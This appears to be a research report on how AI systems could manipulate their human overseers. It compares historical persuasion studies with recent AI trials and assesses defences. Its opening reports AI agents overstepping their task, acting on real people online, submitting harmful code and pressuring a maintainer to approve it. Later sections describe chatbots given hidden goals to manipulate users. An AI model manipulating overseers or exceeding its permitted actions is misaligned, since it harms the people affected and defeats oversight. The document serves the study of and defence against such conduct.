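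AISI had run its challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet aimed at real people or organisations. Investigators counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took such action in nine of its 43 runs, about a fifth, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, so they were not 19 separate attempts to persuade somebody.

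Nobody had told any of the agents to deceive people, but the test conditions made this more likely. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, to see the most the models could do. It had not told them to leave real people alone. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. The error can't be the whole explanation, because some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed.

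The attempt failed because a member of the public suspected that the code was malicious and opened it in a secure, isolated environment, and because the maintainer refused to approve it despite the agent's efforts to change that decision. Running code in isolation is a better check than asking its author what it does, because the result doesn't depend on how persuasive the author is. The consultants who questioned GPT-4 had no comparable way to test its advice within the conversation.

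The maintainer also had an advantage that many overseers lack, because the code came from outside the project and maintainers expect to be wary of strangers. A company's reviewer mostly handles work from a system that has been useful for months. That is closer to the position of Lasse Collin, the XZ Utils maintainer, when he gave a helpful contributor more control. This attempt lasted at most a few days, between 25 and 28 July, so it shows little about what an agent could achieve with two years to earn someone's trust.

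AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but judged that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. The worst outcomes had been stopped by human vigilance, not by a technical barrier that would reliably hold against a more capable agent. We can't infer from one refusal how often maintainers would refuse, and nobody knows how a busier maintainer with no outside help would have responded.

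AISI's investigators also had mixed evidence about when the agent realised its actions were real and how far it believed it was in a fictional test. They saw only a small number of events under unusual conditions, and could not say how likely such behaviour would be elsewhere. If the agent thought the maintainer was fictional, its behaviour would be less worrying as evidence of its motives, but the maintainer was real and would have faced the same request either way.

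AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. On the morning of 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems and stopped every run within about an hour. By then the agent had submitted its code to the project.

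## What separates successful from failed persuasion

The maintainer who rejected an AI agent's harmful code in 2026 and the nurses who set out to give an overdose in 1966 were all doing their ordinary work when a stranger asked for something improper. The table below compares the main cases and the conditions that might explain their different results.

| Case | Outcome | Success rate | Conditions |
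|---|---|---|---|
| American prisoners of war | Undue cooperation | 15 percent of 3,323 Army returnees | Custody, broken-up friendships, up to three years of contact, small first requests |
| American prisoners of war | Refusal to go home | 0.5 percent of about 4,450 survivors | The same, with a far larger request |
| Captured airmen | False germ-warfare confession | 49 percent of 78 | Custody, often long isolation, threats, a large request |
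| Western civilians in Chinese prisons | Change of belief lasting years | Unknown share of perhaps 50 | Custody, cellmates who all agreed, years of contact |
| London workshop guests | Full-time membership after two years | 4 percent of more than 1,000 | Some prior interest, little time alone, a small first request, exit costs that grew |
| Cleared American staff | Recruitment by a foreign service | About 1 in 7 million a year | Often a grievance, sympathy or wish for money; severe penalties |
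| Nurses, 1966 | Set out to give an overdose | 21 of 22 | Apparent authority, haste, an unfamiliar drug, no suspicion of a test |
| Nurses, 1977 | Got ready to give an overdose | 2 of 18 | Apparent authority, a familiar drug, colleagues to consult |
| Staff sent phishing emails | Dangerous action within 15 months | 25 percent of 14,733 | Apparent authority, a very small request |
| Volunteers befriended by an AI | Installed an app | 10 of 22 | A week of daily contact, a small request, no suspicion of a test |
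| Opponents of a policy | Supported it after talking to an AI | 48 percent of opponents | Minutes of contact, a great deal of information, little at stake |
| Analysts working with an AI agent | Chose the option it favoured | 72 points more often than when it favoured the alternative (50 analysts) | Reliance on the AI, an hour of contact, no suspicion, no wrong option |
| Software maintainer, 2026 | Approved harmful code | 0 of 1 | An outsider's request, wariness, outside help |

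These rates measure different things over different periods, so we can't rank the persuaders by them. But custody does not separate the successes from the failures. The Chinese got false confessions from many of the airmen they pressured, yet hardly any American prisoners chose to stay after the war. The nurses of 1966 and the analysts were free to leave, but most of them complied.

The size of the request explains more of why persuasion succeeded or failed. People often did things that looked like part of their job, but seldom agreed to commit a serious crime or change their whole life.

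### The company a prisoner kept

Schein and colleagues asked why prison had changed some American civilians and not others, though with so few interviews they offer their answers only as hypotheses. Physical hardship does not seem to have been decisive. The people who changed most had generally been held in or near Peking, where the prisons were more comfortable, and many of the firmest resisters had lived in the worst conditions.

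Cellmates seem to have mattered more. Peking held prisoners with reformed cellmates, but one Shanghai prison paired strangers and forbade them to talk. They talked anyway, often found that they both hated the authorities, and became better at resisting. Schein and colleagues suspect that a prisoner's attitudes would change only after he had spent time under pressure from reformed cellmates. However, the prisons that used such cellmates also had more skilled staff and a routine built around reform, so the interviews can't show what effect the cellmates would have had in an ordinary prison.

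Knowing Chinese made prisoners easier to influence. One man learned the language in prison and found the pressure much worse once he understood what people were shouting at him. Others protected themselves by "forgetting" their Chinese. An overseer can't use that defence against an AI system, because she has to read what it writes.

### One dissenter in the room

In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) measured the effect of group pressure without the other pressures of a prison. In his line-judging experiments, 123 college students each faced a group of confederates who all gave the same wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds. The students gave that wrong answer in 36.8 percent of those rounds, although people who do the task alone make mistakes less than 1 percent of the time.

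In another series, Asch varied the number of confederates. Subjects gave a wrong answer 3.6 percent of the time against one confederate, 13.6 percent against two, and 31.8 percent against three. Larger groups had little further effect, and the rate against 15 confederates was 31.2 percent.

Breaking the group's unanimity reduced conformity much more than shrinking the group did. When one other person gave the right answers, subjects made a quarter as many errors. Errors also fell, to 9 percent, when the partner disagreed with the group but gave an answer further from the truth. But if a truthful partner went over to the majority after six rounds, subjects conformed about as often as people who had never had a partner. Errors rose less if he left the room. An overseer whose trusted colleague has already accepted an AI system's argument may therefore be no better off than one who works alone.

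In Asch's conformity experiments, some of the subjects who resisted the majority came to think it was right, but kept disagreeing because they felt obliged to report what they saw. This is encouraging for oversight, since a reviewer can refuse an approval without first refuting the argument for it. Less encouragingly, everyone who gave in underestimated how often they had done so.

Later researchers have replicated Asch's conformity result many times. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports an error rate of 33 percent among 210 people tested in groups with five confederates. It cites an earlier analysis of 44 close replications, mostly with male American students, in which the error rate averaged 25 percent. A common criticism is that Asch's subjects had no reason to care about the length of a line. When Franzen and Mader paid people for correct answers, errors fell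 to 25 percent, so social pressure still had an effect. On political statements, people conformed 38 percent of the time.

Asch's subjects were hardly swayed when only one person contradicted them, and a single AI system that disagrees with an overseer is in that person's position. But the subjects could see the lines they were judging, while an overseer often can't see whether a change is safe. The system might also appear as several agents that recommend the same thing, much as several accounts complained about the XZ Utils maintainer. Asch's results can't show whether people give way to three agreeing AI agents as they do to three agreeing people.

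### Orders from an absent authority

Stanley Milgram tested obedience to one person in charge. In the standard version of his electric-shock experiments, the experimenter stayed with the volunteer while an actor in the next room cried out as if in pain. Milgram then ran many variations, and Haslam and colleagues compiled the results from his records.

| Version of the experiment | Continued to the maximum shock |
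|---|---|
| Standard version | 25 of 40 (62.5 percent) |
| Two apparent fellow volunteers refuse | 4 of 40 (10 percent) |
| Two apparent fellow volunteers urge him on | 29 of 40 (72.5 percent) |
| Experimenter leaves, giving a telephone number | 9 of 40 (22.5 percent) |
| Experimenter leaves recorded orders | 15 of 40 (37.5 percent) |
| Two experimenters give conflicting orders | 4 of 20 (20 percent) |
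| A supposed fellow volunteer takes charge | 11 of 20 (55 percent) |
| Volunteer chooses the shock level himself | 1 of 40 (2.5 percent) |
| Someone else gives the shocks while he reads the questions | 37 of 40 (92.5 percent) |

The fall from 25 volunteers to four when two peers refused is much too large to be due to chance. Jerry Burger's partial replication, published in 2009, found weaker evidence that allies help. He stopped everyone at 150 volts for ethical reasons. By then, 70 percent of the 40 people in his standard version were ready to continue, compared with 63 percent of the 30 people who had first watched someone refuse. Burger used only one refuser, and two may be needed when the person giving the orders is in the room.

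Milgram's volunteers also obeyed less when the experimenter was not in the room. Yet in Hofling's study a doctor gave his orders by telephone, and nearly every nurse set out to obey. Milgram's volunteers could hear someone suffering, and many probably wanted a chance to stop, whereas the nurses thought they were giving medicine. Distance may make it easier to disobey an order for people who already want to, but not for people who see nothing wrong with it.

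Formal status had less effect in Milgram's obedience experiments than their reputation suggests. Haslam and colleagues found no reliable difference when Milgram moved the experiment from Yale to a shabby office, and a supposed fellow volunteer who took charge still got 11 of 20 people to give the maximum shock. Firm instructions mattered more, since only one person in 40 went that high when participants chose the level themselves. An AI system has no rank over its overseer, but a confident recommendation at every step might act somewhat like an order.

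The high figure for volunteers who only read the questions suggests that dividing up work is risky, because an overseer who signs off on one part of a long process may feel that somebody else is responsible for the result.

Recordings of Milgram's experiments show that the experimenter often pressed people harder than the published script allowed, and many volunteers seem to have doubted that the shocks were real. These problems make the standard obedience rate of 62.5 percent unreliable. They affect the differences between versions less, unless volunteers were more sceptical in some versions than in others. Milgram's notes suggest they were, so the smaller differences deserve little weight.

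### Small requests and larger ones

In the foot-in-the-door technique, someone asks for a small favour to make agreement to a larger one more likely. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser reported the first experiments on it in 1966. They asked housewives to let several men into their homes to list all their household products. About 22 percent of those who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 53 percent of those who had answered a few questions about soap a few days before. In a second experiment, fewer than 17 percent of homeowners agreed to a large road-safety billboard in their front yard without an earlier request. Of those who had first agreed to put up a small sign about safe driving, 76 percent accepted the billboard.

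The usual explanation is that people learn about themselves partly from what they do. Someone who has put up a small sign may start to see herself as someone who supports such causes, and agreeing to the billboard then seems consistent with that.

Later experiments found a much smaller effect, and none has matched the original. The meta-analysis *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* found a correlation of only 0.17 under the best conditions. If half of all people agree overall, that means about 42 percent agree without the small request and 58 percent agree with it. The technique also worked only when the request served some good cause. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports an attempt to repeat the original study in Ukraine and Poland. The technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland in 2003, and it had no significant effect in either country in 2013.

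In the prison camps, the Chinese captors got prisoners to admit that America had faults, then to write the faults down and sign the list, and then to share it with a wider group. Global Dashboard quotes Schein as saying that only a few men avoided collaboration altogether, and that most did things that seemed trivial to them but were useful to the Chinese.

Segal's team found undue cooperation in 15 percent of returned prisoners, so if most prisoners agreed to something small, most of those went no further. If half of all prisoners agreed to a small request, at most three in ten of that half went on to cooperate seriously. If nearly all of them agreed, the proportion was closer to one in six. To judge whether small concessions led to serious cooperation, we would also need to know how often men cooperated seriously after refusing every small request, and nobody seems to have counted those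 men.

The camps also lacked some of the conditions that make the technique work. A man who signed a petition for cigarettes or out of fear had an obvious explanation for signing, so he had less reason to revise his view of himself. In an experiment by Miron Zuckerman and colleagues, 64 percent of people who had given a short unpaid interview agreed to a longer one, compared with 45 percent of those who had not been asked before. Among people offered $1.50 for the short interview, only 33 percent agreed to the longer one.

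*Roles—Not Rules—for the POW* (Schein, 1963) describes a different way one act led to another. In daily camp life, soldiers could hardly avoid breaking the rule that limited what they could tell their captors. Once a man had broken it, the captors could tell him that he was already in trouble at home and might as well go further. This makes it harder to turn back, even if the man's opinion of himself stays the same.

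Foot-in-the-door pressure probably explains a modest part of the cooperation in the camps, mainly prisoners' move from mild statements to ones more useful to their captors. It explains little about the confessions the Chinese got from many captured airmen by isolating and threatening them. *Communist attempts to elicit false confessions from Air Force prisoners of war* (1957) lists enforcing trivial demands as one of eight methods, along with isolation, exhaustion and occasional indulgences.

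An overseer could be vulnerable to both kinds of escalation. An AI system's requests often serve a good cause, such as getting customers back online, and nobody pays her separately for each approval. Once she has approved one improper request, she would also have to admit to it if she reported the next.

### Sympathy, time and suspicion

Persuaders did better with people who already leaned their way. Schein and colleagues thought that prisoners without a cause or group of their own were easier to change, and that seeing a single act of Communist brutality could make someone almost immune. A prisoner's knowledge of Communist theory mattered less than how well he could judge what his captors wanted and how far they would go to get it. Unification Church members who had been looking for "something" and spies with a grievance fit the same pattern. However, the prisoners, church members and spies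 were all describing themselves after the event.

What people would lose by leaving a group seems to affect whether they stay more than whether they join, as in the Unification Church. Long prison sentences discourage staff with security clearances from spying, but they also make it dangerous for someone who has already passed on a secret to confess.

The effect of long contact is harder to judge. Some of the cases with the longest contact had among the lowest success rates, partly because persuaders spend years on people only when they want something difficult, as Jia Tan did with the maintainer of XZ Utils.

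Most people in the cases with high rates did not realise that someone was trying to influence them. That may have made them easier to persuade, but the requests were also small or routine. Awareness did not always protect people, either. Galanti recognised the church's flattery and enjoyed it anyway, and some guards in the AI-box games let the "AI" out although they knew it was trying to persuade them. The analysts' experience also shows that people can know a partner is an AI without knowing its goal.

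### What an overseer's job supplies

No AI system holds its overseer in custody, so overseers face little of the debility, dependency and dread that Farber and colleagues described, and lasting conversion should be rare. The lack of custody protects less against a single bad approval, which nurses, office staff and software maintainers have given without any of those pressures.

Other conditions may well be present:

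- **Long contact.** A reviewer might work with the same system every day for a year, far longer than participants in any of the experiments spent with an AI.
- **Earned trust.** Most of the system's work will probably be good, so experience will teach her to approve it. Jia Tan and the businessman who befriended Gregg Bergersen both had to create that kind of trust deliberately, while an AI system gets it from doing its job.
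- **Time pressure.** Real deadlines and faults can supply the urgency that Hofling's caller had to invent.
- **Dependence for information.** The system may have written the code, run the tests and summarised the results. An overseer who checks its claims against its own summary has no independent evidence.

Dependence may be especially dangerous when the decision is important. Franzen and Mader describe an experiment in which Baron and colleagues asked 90 people to identify suspects after two confederates had given the same wrong answer. Offering a reward for accuracy cut conformity by about half, to 15 percent, when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was hard, presumably because people who badly wanted to be right relied more on others. The sample was small, and other experiments with rewards have had mixed results. But a conscientious overseer who can't judge a change herself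 might rely on the AI more as the stakes rise.

Isolation varies between workplaces. A reviewer on a night shift may be as alone as Hofling's nurses, while one in an open office can ask a colleague. Overseers also differ in how sympathetic they are to the system. An employer can choose sceptical people, but some overseers may have spent years building the system and want it to succeed.

### Conditions that came together

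We can't tell from the historical cases how much each condition contributed, because several were present at once. Captured airmen were often isolated, frightened and dependent on their interrogators, and guests at Camp K faced a small first request, constant company and no time to reflect.

Persuaders also adapted to their targets. The Chinese kept their harshest treatment for resisters, so it may have been more effective than it looks. Foreign services looked for staff who already had a weakness, so their methods would work less well on a random employee than their record suggests.

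Some conditions may matter only in combination. For example, a year of daily contact might be risky for an overseer only if she discusses her decisions with no one but the AI. Asch and Milgram could change one condition at a time, but they studied strangers for a single session. No published experiment appears to have separately varied length of contact, earned trust and access to colleagues among people who oversee an AI system. A reviewer who has worked alone with the same system for a year is in a position similar to that of people who gave in, but we can't say how much safer a second reviewer or a shorter posting would make her.

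## Defences that have been tested

Employers can do little about how persuasive an AI system is, but they decide how its overseers train, what they see when making a decision, and who else has to agree. Armies, hospitals and banks have used similar defences for decades. They adopted most of them after something went wrong and seldom ran experiments to see whether they helped. In 2026, researchers ran three randomised trials of warnings for people talking to a manipulative AI.

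### The Code of Conduct and resistance training

The behaviour of American prisoners in Korea led President Eisenhower to issue a six-article Code of Conduct in August 1955. Servicemen had to keep resisting after capture, try to escape, refuse special favours and keep faith with other prisoners. Under Article V, a prisoner was "bound to give only name, rank, service number, and date of birth", and had to evade further questions as best he could.

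The Vietnam War was the first large test of the Code. *The Armed Forces Code of Conduct* (Lamar, Merritt and Sawhill, 1974), written by three Air Force colonels who had each spent more than five years as prisoners in North Vietnam, analysed a survey of 308 returned prisoners. Under threat of severe punishment during their first interrogations, 2 percent of respondents gave what they considered important military information, and 11 percent made propaganda statements or recordings. Under "significant pain" (the survey's wording), the figures were 13 and 26 percent. Respondents generally rated deception, threats and other non-physical pressure as ineffective.

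That seems encouraging for overseers, who face only words, but 99 percent of the respondents had attended a military survival school, so we can't tell how untrained men would have done. The prisoners also hated their captors. The future senator John McCain wrote in *The Code of Conduct and the Vietnam Prisoners of War* that humiliations such as compulsory bowing had stiffened the prisoners' resistance. He reported that many former prisoners thought their captors might have sent home grateful and sympathetic men if they had strictly observed the Geneva Convention. An AI system that is polite and useful every day gives its overseer no such reason to resist.

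Article V worked badly as a tactic. About 79 percent of the respondents thought sticking to the four permitted facts was a fairly or very ineffective way to protect important information, while 65 percent said they had managed to deflect their interrogators with unimportant information. The Air Force taught the four facts as one technique among several, but the Army and Navy taught that a prisoner could say nothing else. Lamar and colleagues report that men who had learned the strict version felt they had betrayed their country once they gave in, and that their captors could easily exploit this guilt. After a review in 1976, President Carter removed the word "only" from Article V.

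An overseer's rules could have the same gap if they forbid approving a certain kind of request but don't cover what she should do after she has approved one. She may then hide the mistake and become easier to pressure.

McCain credited the Code with the prisoners' generally admirable record. That claim is hard to test because most of the prisoners in Vietnam were officers and aircrew, who cannot fairly be compared with the hungry young soldiers captured in Korea. McCain gave at least as much weight to communication. The prisoners risked severe punishment to tap coded messages to each other through the walls. He judged morale and conduct outstanding in one building, where about 15 men were in constant contact, and unsatisfactory in another ten feet away, where the men did not keep in contact. The men with better morale may simply have been more willing to tap, but the contrast fits Asch's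 finding that a single ally makes it much easier to resist a group.

Survival schools still train people at high risk of capture. *The catecholamine neurotransmitter precursor tyrosine increases anger* describes a two-week American course with a week of classes, then several days each of living outdoors and of mock captivity and interrogation. The theory is that people who have coped with a stressful experience once will cope better the next time. One study of 335 soldiers in *A systematic review of resilient performance in defence and security settings* measured how trainees performed in the exercise, but researchers can't measure whether the exercise helps in real captivity.

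McCain thought mock prison compounds were unavoidably unrealistic and wanted more case studies instead. Drills for people who oversee AI can be more realistic, because their employer can have an AI system argue for an improper approval in the same software they use every day. An hour of this every few months would cost far less than a survival course, but nobody seems to have tested whether it works.

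### Inoculation

William McGuire, an American psychologist, compared a belief that nobody attacks to a person raised without exposure to germs. In an experiment he published with Demetrios Papageorgis in 1961, students read attacks on truisms, such as the value of brushing one's teeth after every meal. On a 15-point scale, agreement averaged 12.6 without an attack and 6.6 after one. When students read arguments in favour of the truism before the attack, agreement afterwards was only slightly higher, at 7.4. It was 10.3 when they first read some arguments against the truism, along with replies to them.

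Belief in a safety rule may be of this kind. Maria, the invented code reviewer, believed in the two-signature rule, but she might never have heard a good argument for breaking it until the AI system made one. McGuire's results suggest that her employer should have shown her such arguments, along with replies to them, instead of only repeating why the rule mattered.

Later research found that inoculation has a moderate benefit. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis by Banas and Rains with average effects of 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations. At that size, the average inoculated person would resist persuasion better than about 65 percent of people who were not inoculated. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) cites a newer meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, in which inoculation helped people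 judge what to believe without making them distrust everything.

However, recognising a manipulation tactic and judging whether a claim is true are different skills. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite another five studies, with 7,286 people, in which inoculation against emotional manipulation made people better at recognising it. They got better at telling true from false only when the researchers also reminded them to think about accuracy. Most of this research also used fixed messages, such as articles and social media posts, whereas an AI system can change its argument when the first one fails.

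### Warnings during the conversation

Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared preparing people for manipulation beforehand with warning them during a live conversation. They asked 150 Americans to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot. At ten points the chatbot followed hidden instructions to manipulate them, for example by flattering them or praising one hotel over a better and cheaper one nearby. A separate model monitored the conversation for manipulation. In two of the five groups, when the model detected manipulation, an animated dog barked and a message prompted the participant to think again.

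| Defence (30 people in each group) | Manipulative suggestions followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7 percent |
| Briefing on the tactics beforehand | 60.0 percent |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of a tactic | 59.3 percent |
| Warning during the chat that people could dismiss | 53.7 percent |
| Warning during the chat that required a written reply | 63.0 percent |

Only the warning that people could dismiss did significantly better than no defence. Half of the people without a defence chose the worse hotel, compared with 13 percent of those who got this warning. But the groups were small, and the effect of the briefings fell just short of significance, so the trial does not show that briefings are useless. The two kinds of warning did not differ significantly, so the trial also does not show that demanding a written reply does harm.

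The warnings changed what people did without making them more aware of the manipulation. Participants could flag any message they found manipulative, yet 80 percent never flagged any of the ten. An employer therefore can't rely on overseers' reports of how often they have noticed manipulation to find out whether a defence works.

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect. Each of its 120 participants discussed four decisions with an AI: whom to hire, which fund to invest in, which strategy to present to a board, and how much access to their files to give a coding agent. In two of the four conversations, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting access to the participant's whole home folder. For half of the participants, a second model, the "warden", read the conversation and could send them private advice after each message, but could not block anything.

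The manipulative AI succeeded 65.4 percent of the time without a warden and 30.4 percent with one. The warden cut its success rate by 45 percentage points for the investment, 39 for file access and 38 for the board pitch. The 19-point drop for the hiring decision was not statistically significant. Some people in the 65.4 percent might have chosen badly without persuasion, but that can't explain the difference between the groups.

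In the human trial, the warden was an older and weaker model than the one it watched. This matters because an employer may not have a trustworthy adviser as capable as the system it worries about. Wachowiak and colleagues also tested wardens of different strengths, with AI models in place of the human participants. The manipulator succeeded in 34.7 percent of these conversations without a warden, 13.5 percent with a weak one and 10.8 percent with one as capable as itself. No single model predicted people's behaviour well, so the exact figures may not carry over to humans. The human trial is better evidence that a weaker adviser can help, though it tested only one such adviser.

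Smith and colleagues ran the largest of the three trials, called DISARM, with 488 Americans who asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, such as nudging someone who asked about managing money toward high-risk decisions. After its third reply, about half the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, followed by a short tutorial. From then on, a label marked each manipulative reply, and these participants could click to see the suspicious phrase, the tactic and the likely motive. On a 100-point scale, participants without the warnings moved 15.3 points toward the belief the chatbot was promoting, while those with the warnings moved 3.3 points.

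This near-disappearance of the effect is probably the best that warnings could achieve. The labels were accurate because they came from the chatbot's own plan, in which it chose a tactic before writing each reply. When the researchers tested an ordinary detector on the conversation alone, its results hardly matched those of human judges, who agreed only moderately with each other. People who have just read that a chatbot is manipulating them may also be reluctant to admit that it changed their minds.

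Even with accurate labels, 40 percent of participants' messages contained no resistance, and fewer than one in 20 challenged the chatbot's motives. An overseer might likewise keep chatting politely with a system she knows is trying to steer her.

In all three trials, members of the public made low-stakes choices in a single session. Repeated warnings tend to lose their effect as people get used to them, and an overseer could see thousands in a year. A warden built on the same model as the system it watches might also share that system's preferences and so give no warning.

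### Losing good advice

A defence that makes people more suspicious may also make them reject sound advice. In the warden trial, people followed an honest AI's good advice 8.6 points less often when they had a warden. The warden sometimes misclassified ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. It also encouraged some investors' fear of the worst case and treated advice to maximise expected returns as possible manipulation.

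The rise in rejected good recommendations looks small compared with the 35-point fall in successful manipulation, but most of what an AI system recommends is presumably honest. If ten of 1,000 recommendations were manipulative and both rates from the trial applied, the warden would prevent between three and four bad approvals, and people would reject about 85 more good recommendations. That would be worthwhile only if approving a bad recommendation did at least 24 times as much damage as rejecting a good one. Letting a system copy itself out of its developer's control would easily do that much damage, but approving a badly worded report would not.

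The other trials provide less evidence about this drawback. Smith and colleagues did not include an honest chatbot. In the Watchdog trial, the detector raised about four alarms per participant on messages that were not meant to be manipulative, but the published rates cover only the manipulative suggestions.

A suspicious overseer can grant limited access instead of refusing outright. In the warden trial's file-access task, people who grew wary of an honest agent usually offered it something narrower, such as the particular file it needed. The agent could still do its job, and a dishonest one would have gained little. If a warning leads to a check or a smaller permission, a false alarm wastes minutes rather than preventing a good decision. Anthropic's study of analysts suggested that avoiding the AI altogether could be worse.

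### Rules about who approves, and when

**Two-person approval.** American nuclear forces require two authorised people to be present whenever anyone works on a nuclear weapon, and each must know enough to recognise a wrong step by the other. Nobody has run an experiment on this rule, and locks, codes and vetting also help explain why there has been no known unauthorised launch. Making several people responsible for a check does not guarantee that anyone does it. In August 2007, crews in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Several people should have checked the missiles, but nobody noticed the mistake for about 36 hours.

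In a study published in 2021, Johanna Westbrook and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine at an Australian children's hospital. The nurses usually carried out the required double checks, but the second nurse rarely worked out the answer independently, and the checks made little difference to the number or severity of errors. A second approver who reads the first one's conclusion, or the AI system's summary, may be equally ineffective. The second approver should instead start from the logs, code or test results and record a view before hearing the first approver's, although this takes nearly twice the staff time.

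**Call-backs.** Banks and companies often confirm an unusual payment by phoning a number they already have. The support for this practice comes mostly from custom and bad experience. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with people who appeared to be the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The employee had been suspicious of the original message but was reassured by the AI-generated imitations on the call. Calling the officer on a known number would probably have exposed the fraud. An overseer can similarly check an AI system's claim against records the system cannot change, or ask the customer who supposedly has the problem.

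A waiting period gives an overseer time to sleep and to ask someone who hasn't heard the AI system's case. British banks, for example, have been able since October 2024 to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they suspect fraud. A delay may not make the AI's case less persuasive. Most of the AI's effect in the contest with champion debaters had faded after five to ten months, but nobody knows how much fades overnight. Waiting also harms customers when they really cannot log in. An employer could approve in advance a limited emergency fix that is easy to reverse, and make everything else wait.

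**Rotation.** Many banks make staff in sensitive posts take two consecutive weeks of holiday so that someone else sees their work. Jérôme Kerviel, whose hidden trades cost the French bank Société Générale €4.9 billion in 2008, had taken almost no holiday the year before. Organisations with such rules tend to lose less to fraud, though they may also just be better run. Moving overseers between systems would limit how much trust one system could build with one person. But a new overseer would know less about what is normal for that system, and information gets lost in handovers. When nine North American hospitals introduced a structured handover for junior doctors, medical errors fell by 23 percent.

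**Criteria written beforehand.** Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen showed in 2005 that people adjust their standards to fit the answer they prefer. Participants choosing a police chief tended to rate whichever qualification the male candidate had as more important. The bias disappeared when they committed to their criteria before learning the candidates' sex. An AI system could similarly persuade an overseer to lower her standard for what counts as safe, but this is harder if she has written the standard down beforehand.

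She could also record her own answer before reading the system's. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research in which steps like this reduced over-reliance on AI in one-off decisions. They also cite a case in which three such measures did not help 373 people who were judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Writing criteria takes little effort for routine approvals but is difficult for a situation nobody has foreseen.

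**Easy reporting.** In the Zurich phishing study, the first reports arrived within minutes, soon enough to warn others. Overseers need an equally quick way to report an AI system that pushes for an approval. It should also protect people who have already given the approval. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA and usually avoid a penalty if the mistake was unintentional. It is hard to say how many accidents this has prevented, but an overseer with similar protection would have less reason to hide a first lapse. The main drawback is the time someone must spend reading the reports, including many false alarms.

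### Practices for people overseeing AI

Nobody has tested any of these defences on working overseers whom an AI was trying to manipulate. In the table below, "strong" means a large randomised trial on people at work supports the practice. "Moderate" means experiments or careful measurements in other settings support it, and "weak" means the support comes mainly from individual cases, custom or reasoning.

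| Practice | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Do not count a yearly training course as protection | Training barely reduced phishing failures in the large trial at UC San Diego Health | Strong |
| Have a separate model warn the overseer while she is deciding | Manipulation succeeded less often in the trials by Wachowiak and colleagues and Poonsiriwong and colleagues | Moderate |
| Show overseers the best arguments for breaking each rule, with replies | McGuire's experiments and later meta-analyses; the one trial with a live AI was inconclusive | Moderate |
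| Make the second approver start from the original evidence | Double checks that were not independent did little in a children's hospital | Moderate |
| Write the criteria for approval before the request arrives | Uhlmann and Cohen's hiring experiments; mixed results for related measures with AI advice | Moderate |
| Provide a one-step way to report pressure, with no penalty for admitting a mistake | Fast reports in the Zurich phishing study; guilt among prisoners in Vietnam | Moderate for speed, weak for the promise of no penalty |
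| Check unusual claims outside the AI system's control | The Arup fraud; the stranger who ran an AI agent's harmful code in isolation | Weak |
| Wait overnight before an approval that nobody can undo | Banking custom | Weak |
| Move overseers to a different system from time to time | Banking custom and fraud surveys | Weak |

Practices with weak evidence may still be more useful than better-tested ones. Checking a claim against a source the AI system does not control has little formal evidence behind it, but it is the only practice in the table that could directly show an overseer that the system is lying.

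Using every practice on every approval would stop most work, and overseers would soon look for ways around the practices. The slow ones, such as a second approver and an overnight wait, make most sense for the few approvals that could do lasting damage, like giving a system wider network access or access to its own weights. An employer should list those approvals in advance, because an AI system seeking a quick signature would have an incentive to describe its request as routine.

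## Estimating the risk to a team of overseers

No study has measured how likely an AI system is to get an improper approval from a team of overseers, but simple arithmetic can show which facts about a team matter most. The inputs below are illustrations, not estimates. The main one is a 4 percent chance that an overseer approves an improper request, taken from the share of London workshop guests who were full-time members of the Unification Church two years later. Joining a church is a much bigger step than signing an approval, so the real figure could be far higher for a routine request, though it could be far lower for one that looks like a crime.

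### When one approval is enough

Suppose an AI system makes one attempt on each of n overseers, who each give way with probability p and decide independently. Each of them refuses with probability 1 − p. The team holds out only if everyone refuses, and the chance of that is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. Otherwise at least one person gives way, so the system's chance of success is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

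If each person's chance of giving way, p, is 4 percent, the chance that at least one member of a 25-person team gives way is 64 percent. For a team of five, it is 18 percent. To get the risk for 25 people below 5 percent, an employer would have to cut p to about 0.2 percent, a twentieth of the starting figure. No trial of training or warnings has produced a reduction that large. It is probably easier to reduce the number of people who can grant the approval alone.

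Real overseers don't decide independently, and some are easier to persuade than others. If all 25 had the same training, read the same message and always reacted alike, the chance that any of them gave way would be only 4 percent, but all 25 would give way together. If instead 24 would never give way and one always would, the average would still be 4 percent, but an AI system that asked everybody would be certain to succeed. An average rate from a staff test can therefore hide a serious weakness, and a system that works with the whole team every day might learn whom to ask.

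### When two people must approve

If two overseers must both approve a request and they decide independently, the chance that both give way is p × p. When p is 4 percent, that is 0.16 percent, or one request in 625, compared with one in 25 for a single overseer. But two people who work in the same office and read the same material tend to make the same mistakes. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, r, which is 0 when the two people's decisions are unrelated and 1 when they always decide alike.

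To see the effect of r, imagine that on a fraction r of requests both overseers simply react to the same thing, such as a misleading summary, and so give the same answer. On those requests both give way with probability p. On the rest they decide independently, and both give way with probability p². Adding the two parts in proportion gives r·p + (1 − r)·p², which simplifies to:

p² + r·p(1 − p)

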